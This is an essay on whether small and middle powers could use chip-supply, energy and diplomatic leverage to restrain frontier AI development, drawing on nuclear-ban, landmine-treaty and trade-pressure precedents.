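Withholding equipment could do more than closing a market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips, and two South Korean companies and an American one make most of the fast memory the chips need. An article in Persuasion, an online magazine, describes this supply chain as unusually narrow and controlled by Western countries and like-minded democracies. But none of the states that hold key parts of the chain is small by population. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and Taiwan 23 million.

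If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, at least until they needed parts or repairs. Stopping exports would mainly slow the building of new factories. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales before, but to China, at the request of the United States.

American rules already limit how freely the Netherlands could act. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American export controls reach some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington can use these rules to stop a sale to China, but not to force ASML to sell to an American factory. It could still retaliate against a refusal to sell, because ASML makes parts of its light source in San Diego and could not easily replace them.

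A few small states hold minor positions in the chip supply chain. The Swiss company VAT makes most of the vacuum valves that chip factories use. An Austrian company, IMS Nanofabrication, makes machines that write the patterns for ASML's machines to print, but the American chipmaker Intel owns most of it. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. A Swiss ban on valve exports would be a serious nuisance, but a valve is much easier to copy than an ASML machine.

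Energy and data-centre sites give small states less leverage than they might seem to. Norway and Iceland have cheap, clean electricity, and in July 2025 OpenAI announced a project planned to have 100,000 Nvidia chips near Narvik, in northern Norway. Ireland's data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024. But a company that dislikes Norway's conditions can build in Texas or Abu Dhabi instead. Norway would have more influence once the chips were installed, but it could use that influence only once, because other companies would then be wary of building there. The United States could also stop supplying the chips. And since most AI computing is in the United States and China, a coalition of other countries could shut down little of it.

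Skilled people are even harder to use as leverage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have researchers in Zurich, but Switzerland cannot stop them from moving to California. MIRI proposes that members forbid their citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere in the world. If small states alone adopted this rule, it would probably drive some of their best researchers abroad for good.

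### Retaliation

The ten-country example assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Suppose instead that each outsider's retaliation makes every member 0.5 worse off. A club of six would then leave each member 1 worse off than no treaty, and the club would need seven members to be worthwhile. A single outsider as large as the United States could do far more harm than four small ones.

Brookings expects the United States to react even if middle powers only build some AI capacity of their own. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors, or remind its allies that they depend on it for defence. Brookings recommends that middle powers prepare by stockpiling chips, buying from several suppliers and making sure they can move their work between cloud companies. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could use their supply positions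 to hurt the United States in return, but Brookings advises against making such threats, which would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

Leicht makes a stronger criticism of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan. He calls the plan admirably honest about what stopping superintelligence would take, but says it has no off-ramps and offers "great rewards for defection". The United States could offer one member cheap chips and a trade deal to leave, then repeat the offer to the next. One co-author has conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. But those penalties would also make governments more reluctant to join. The co-author also argues that governments will refuse such offers if they truly believe that superintelligence could destroy them, or allow whoever builds it first to dissolve their states. Few governments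 currently act as if they believe this.

### Finding other suppliers

A country that loses a supplier will look for another or build its own. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of several chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own production. Liu (2026) cites this in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* as a warning against using trade as a weapon. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, American chip controls have similarly strengthened the Chinese government's determination to stop depending on foreigners.

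Competitors can also supply what a country withholds. When the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chip equipment to China in October 2022, it risked leaving that market to Dutch and Japanese companies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that those companies could then have found it profitable to develop replacements for the American machines and later compete with American firms elsewhere. The United States therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own controls. A coalition that withheld equipment from the United States would likewise need every important supplier to take part.

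Replacing ASML would take much longer than replacing a chemical. China has been trying for years, and MIRI describes its progress as slow. According to the middle-power plan, superpowers could develop domestic supply chains within a handful of years. An embargo might therefore delay them by a few years, which could be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate, but the embargo could be used only once.

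### Members that want the models

Most middle powers put innovation ahead of governance, according to ECFR's *Capability club*. They were reminded of their dependence on American models in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models, Mythos and Fable. The government later lifted the order. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026).

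The Carnegie paper argues that a country's best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. In its "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast, the gap is large and the United States restricts access to the best systems. A country with something the Americans need could then use it to keep its access. The paper concludes that such leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

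They therefore agree with the middle-power plan that supply-chain leverage is worth having, but they would use it to get models instead of stopping them. Forethought, a British research group, also advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and to keep some economic and military leverage. A government can't easily use the same leverage both to get models and to stop them. If the Netherlands promised ASML machines in exchange for American models, it would have to break that promise to join an embargo.

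The gap in capability between free models and the best ones also affects how useful a club would be. If free models were nearly as good as the best ones, members would lose little by refusing models that had not passed their tests, but a rule about companies' sales would not help much because anyone could download a dangerous model. If the gap were large, only a few companies would have the dangerous systems. A club could do the most good in that case, but each member would also give up the most by following its rules.

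The United States may also ask its partners to stay out of competing initiatives. Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which would tell governments that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target seems to be China's new AI organisation, but a coalition to restrict AI exports would also fit the description. The United States may never send the letter, and Kazakhstan has so far been able to sign Pax Silica, join the Chinese organisation and endorse the Norway-Finland call.

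### A state that expects to win

The threat of penalties may fail against a government that thinks superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, or enough power to defeat or control every other country. Most economists' estimates put the United States' gains from foreign trade at about 2% to 8% of its income, or roughly $0.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion a year. If, hypothetically, its leaders thought they had a 20% chance of winning something worth $100 trillion, that chance would be worth $20 trillion to them. Even at the top of the range for trade gains, a complete embargo by every other country would have to last more than eight years to cost the United States that much.

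Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have good reason to attack before that country builds it. The race also raises the chance that somebody loses control of the technology. A leader who believed there was even a 10% chance of this killing everyone in their country would hardly need a tariff to make them stop, provided the other side stopped too.

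This suggests that a small state could achieve more by convincing the great powers of the danger than by penalising them. Persuasion also has limits. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) concedes that some powerful actors may be too attracted by the prospect of winning to be deterred, and argues that the others would have to make it impossible for those actors to build superintelligence. Small states lack the means to do that, so they would depend on the United States or China to act.

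According to the middle-power plan itself, even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close. A club would therefore have to form early, while its members still doubted that they needed it.

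## How larger powers press coalitions and why members leave

Great powers have weakened coalitions by pressing their allies, threatening trade and making deals among themselves. Some members have also left because they felt less safe than when they joined. Small states have some defences, though the evidence for most of them is thin.

### Pressure on allies over the nuclear ban

On 17 October 2016, ten days before a UN committee voted on whether to negotiate a nuclear ban, the US mission to NATO sent a paper to allies and partners. In it, the mission asked them to vote against the talks, "not to merely abstain" (Reif, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*, 2016). It also asked them to stay away if the talks went ahead, according to ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016).

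The American objections were mainly military. A UN working group had listed possible elements of a ban, and the United States said that at least nine of them would directly affect its ability to extend nuclear protection to allies (InDepthNews). For instance, an ally that joined might break the treaty by helping Americans plan or train for nuclear use. The Dutch peace group PAX replied in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) that the list was only a collection of suggestions, and that members of a ban could still belong to a military alliance. ICAN pointed out that the United States was predicting serious military effects from a treaty that was supposedly a waste of its supporters' time.

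The committee approved the talks by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, so the United States failed to stop them. But every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained after its parliament pressed the government to vote yes.

Most of the allies would probably have voted no anyway. Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in March 2013, but it elected a more conservative government that September, three years before the American paper. Norway's foreign minister said in *Norway votes against nuclear disarmament resolution in the UN* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016) that Norway would not support proposals that weakened NATO, and that a ban without any nuclear-armed state would not advance disarmament. The American paper may have had more effect in turning abstentions into votes against and in keeping wavering allies out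 of the talks.

In 2020 the United States wrote to countries that had ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to Washington Examiner's *US calls for UN members to ditch nuclear weapons ban*. The Associated Press revealed the letter on 21 October, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020)). Honduras became the 50th country to ratify three days later, although it hosts American troops and depends heavily on the American market. No party is known to have withdrawn because of the letter. It may have discouraged some governments that had not yet ratified, but most recipients had no American nuclear protection to lose.

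Sweden, with about 10 million people, is the best example of a supporter that changed course. Sweden was not yet in NATO but had moved closer to the alliance because of Russia. It voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, despite objections to parts of the text, and the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2017) then announced an inquiry into whether to join. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that year that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could harm military cooperation.

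The inquiry advised against joining the treaty "in its present form". ICAN called the inquiry one-sided in SLMK's *Report for the Swedish parliament on Swedish accession to the TPNW* (2019). In July 2019 the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, announced that Sweden would not sign. She said that the treaty did not clearly define nuclear weapons and lacked a majority in parliament. Associated Press (2019) added that the government was divided, partly over how signing might affect relations with other countries. American pressure was therefore only one of several reasons, though it probably strengthened the treaty's Swedish opponents. Sweden chose to be an observer instead, and joined NATO in 2024.

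Chatham House (2021) notes that several other NATO partners joined the treaty, while some stayed out, often citing their security and cooperation with the alliance. Austria and Ireland, which both joined, were not seeking an American security guarantee, so the United States had less to threaten them with.

### When the threat changes

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty. The government argued that Russia used these weapons and that Lithuania should not deny itself a means of defence, although the country had no cluster munitions at the time. On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

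Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty too. They said the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland followed. According to the Russian news outlet RBC, President Stubb said Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a country outside the treaty. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All but Poland have fewer than 10 million people.

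Doubts about the United States may have contributed to the decision by Poland and the Baltic states to leave the landmine ban treaty. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that they announced it after the United States had suggested it might put conditions on its promise to defend NATO allies. A small country that trusts its protector less has more reason to keep weapons it might otherwise give up.

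Antipersonnel mines slow infantry and make it harder for soldiers to remove anti-tank mines by hand. But *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) points out that the treaty never covered anti-vehicle mines, so its members could already lay those. Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that the army saw no need for the banned mines, but he wanted the region to decide together (Euronews, 2025). Estonia therefore seems to have left largely out of solidarity with its neighbours. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, though its border is only about 200 km long, compared with over 1,300 km for Finland's.

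Critics objected mainly to the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the added risk unnecessary, and 101 Nobel laureates appealed to governments to defend the treaty. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, opposed the withdrawals but accepted that the countries' fears were legitimate. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued that the treaty was meant to govern conduct in war, so governments undermined the law if they obeyed it in peacetime and dropped it when war seemed possible.

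Türk is right that a rule of war is worth little if countries drop it when they expect to fight. But the five governments raised a serious objection, that a ban only the defender obeys can help the attacker. That problem would be worse for a ban on a weapon with greater military value, such as an advanced AI system.

The withdrawals are already leading to new production. According to the annual Landmine Monitor, as reported in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, starting in 2026. That is more than a quarter of the number all the treaty's parties have destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

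The remaining parties to the Mine Ban Treaty expressed "regret" over the withdrawals at their meeting in December 2025. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this was too weak. The parties were firmer with Ukraine, which had tried to suspend the treaty during its war with Russia. They said the treaty did not allow suspension. According to Landmine Monitor, Ukraine has nevertheless been making and using antipersonnel mines, including some that it 3D-prints or drops from drones.

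So far, no country outside Russia's neighbourhood has followed the five that left the Mine Ban Treaty. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined since the start of 2025, and the treaty now has 162 parties (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026). Lebanon joined during a conflict, so greater danger does not always make a government want landmines.

### Trade and technology

In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations harmed American companies. Canada had a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and on 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada said it would repeal it. The talks resumed, but in August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25%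 to 35%, so Canada gained little by giving in.

New Zealand dropped a similar tax in May 2025, before it took effect. Its revenue minister said the government preferred a global solution, but the risk of American tariffs probably also discouraged it from going ahead alone.

These were taxes, and a government might fight harder to keep a safety rule, but Trump also made threats over regulation. In August 2025 he threatened to impose more tariffs on countries that kept digital rules he considered discriminatory, and to limit exports of American chips to them. Chip limits would be a serious threat to a country that wanted to test AI models or run its own.

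The European Union has more power to resist. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under its digital rules, and the United States responded by barring a former European commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country. In November the Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, but European companies had also asked for the delay, and the proposal kept the main duties on the most powerful models. Denmark or Estonia would have found it much harder to resist alone.

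Reliance on American computing services gives the United States another means of pressure. In February 2025 it imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.

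American companies have roughly 70% of the European cloud market, so an American order to cut off a government's access could disrupt hospitals and tax offices. Denmark's digital ministry began moving its own staff off Microsoft's office software in 2025, but replacing a frontier model would be much harder than replacing office software. When the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, no small state could have built a substitute. No government is known to have left an AI coalition because of this dependence, but few would admit it, and some may decide not to join.

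### Deals between the great powers

On 25 September 2026, four days after Norway and Finland launched their call, the American government announced an AI dialogue with China. The two countries also agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents and planned to hold their next exchange by November. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They did not agree on any limits for AI models.

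The United States prefers direct talks with China to an international body. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. If the two countries with most of the frontier developers deal directly with each other, they have less reason to join an institution proposed by a small country such as Norway. Other governments may also decide that the two are handling the problem adequately.

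Small states should still hope that the dialogue succeeds. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries proposed a way for scientists to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. The following July, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left the wider talks in Geneva, met in Moscow and agreed within two weeks to ban tests everywhere except underground. Their treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and most other countries soon joined it. But the three powers kept testing underground for decades.

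An American-Chinese deal on AI might similarly remove the dangers that worry both governments and leave others in place. The two governments could warn each other about an escaped model without warning small states such as Barbados, or agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else while continuing to improve their own. A small state will probably not get a seat at these talks, but it could ask the two powers for something that requires little of them, such as a promise to pass on warnings of incidents that might cross borders.

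### Which defences have evidence behind them

Acting as a large group works better when the great power does not threaten a specific penalty. The 2016 vote and the 2020 letter support this, because the ban's supporters outnumbered its opponents by more than three to one and came from every region. Large numbers help less under a consensus rule. The 163 votes for rules on autonomous weapons did not produce a negotiating mandate in Geneva a month later, and the Red Cross is still urging governments to "find a way to deliver", Anews reports.

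Threats against individual countries can also break up a majority. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Before the final vote in October, three American cabinet secretaries publicly threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties. The members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained even though the European Union wanted to go ahead.

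Sharing the cost of such penalties might have kept some supporters from withdrawing. China blocked Lithuanian goods from late 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. The European Union took the case to the World Trade Organization, and Taiwan created a $200 million fund to invest in Central Europe, with Lithuania as its first priority. Lithuania did not rename the office, although its later governments have tried to repair relations with China. But China was then buying only about 1% of Lithuania's exports. Allies would find it much harder to compensate Canada, which sells about three-quarters of its exports to the United States.

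Longer notice periods can stop a hasty withdrawal. South Africa and Gambia told the UN in late 2016 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's notice. A South African court then ruled that the government should have asked parliament first, and Gambia elected a new president. Both countries cancelled their withdrawals within five months, but by then a three-month notice period would have run out.

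The landmine treaty's notice period did less to keep members in. Members must give six months' notice, and a country at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. The five countries that left met both conditions by leaving before any war reached them. Ukraine, already at war, could not legally leave but used mines anyway. A three-year notice period might have delayed the new factories in Poland, but it might also have made Poland less willing to join. No country has yet tested the nuclear ban's twelve-month notice period.

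The evidence better supports starting with commitments that allies can accept. Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members belong to the cluster munitions treaty, which lets members fight alongside countries that use the weapon, while none belongs to the nuclear ban. The comparison is rough, because NATO's defence depends much more on nuclear weapons than on cluster munitions. Sweden complained about the ban's definitions, so clearer wording might have won a few more signatures, but it would not have reconciled the ban with American nuclear protection. A commitment that every ally can accept may also require little of the United States. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty shows that even generous terms may not keep a member that feels threatened.

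A few small states have benefited from rivalry between great powers. Iceland, with a little over 200,000 people, had a series of disputes with Britain over fishing limits. When British ports shut out Icelandic fish in 1952, the Soviet Union bought much of the catch. In the 1970s Iceland threatened to close the American-run air base at Keflavík, which NATO used to track Soviet submarines, and the other allies pressed Britain to settle. Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile limit in 1976.

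Iceland wanted something that required almost no sacrifice from the United States, and it had a base that the Americans badly needed. A country that asked the United States to restrict its AI companies would be asking for far more. It might still use Chinese interest to get better terms on chips or a place in a testing programme, but if it seemed ready to change sides, the Americans might stop sharing technology with it altogether.

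### Private influence or public opposition

Some allies argue that they can do more good by keeping quiet in public and using their influence in Washington. The 2016 vote count supports this argument. If Norway had switched sides, the result would have been 124 to 37 instead of 123 to 38, and the talks would still have gone ahead. But Norway might have lost some of its standing in NATO, as New Zealand did in ANZUS.

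This argument holds only if Norway had influence to lose. From 2007 it worked with Britain on how inspectors could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning its design, and it later chaired a UN expert group on verification. This work could be valuable if the nuclear powers ever agree to disarm. But it is hard to identify any American warhead that was retired because of Norway's requests. Outsiders also can't easily check private influence, so a government that does nothing can claim to be working behind the scenes.

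Public opposition also has a weakness, because a government can take credit for a vote that changes nothing. The nuclear ban treaty has probably done little to prevent a nuclear war, so giving up even modest influence for it could be a bad trade. Austria had no alliance to protect, so it gave up much less by leading the campaign for it than Norway would have.

An ally can sometimes stay in an alliance without supporting all of its nuclear policy. Norway and Denmark stayed in NATO while refusing to host nuclear weapons in peacetime. An ally that cannot vote for a proposal can also abstain. In 2016 the United States specifically asked its allies not to abstain, so it evidently thought abstentions mattered. The Dutch abstained, attended the negotiations and stayed in NATO.

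Private influence is most likely to work when the larger power is undecided, the request is small and the smaller state has something to offer. A general appeal to the United States to accept global governance of AI currently meets none of these conditions. A request for early warning of AI incidents might meet them, particularly if Norway or Singapore made it and offered useful test results in return.

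Governments that choose to make a request privately could set a deadline for going public. For example, Norway could start asking the United States now to share incident warnings, and raise the matter publicly at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 if the United States has not agreed by then.
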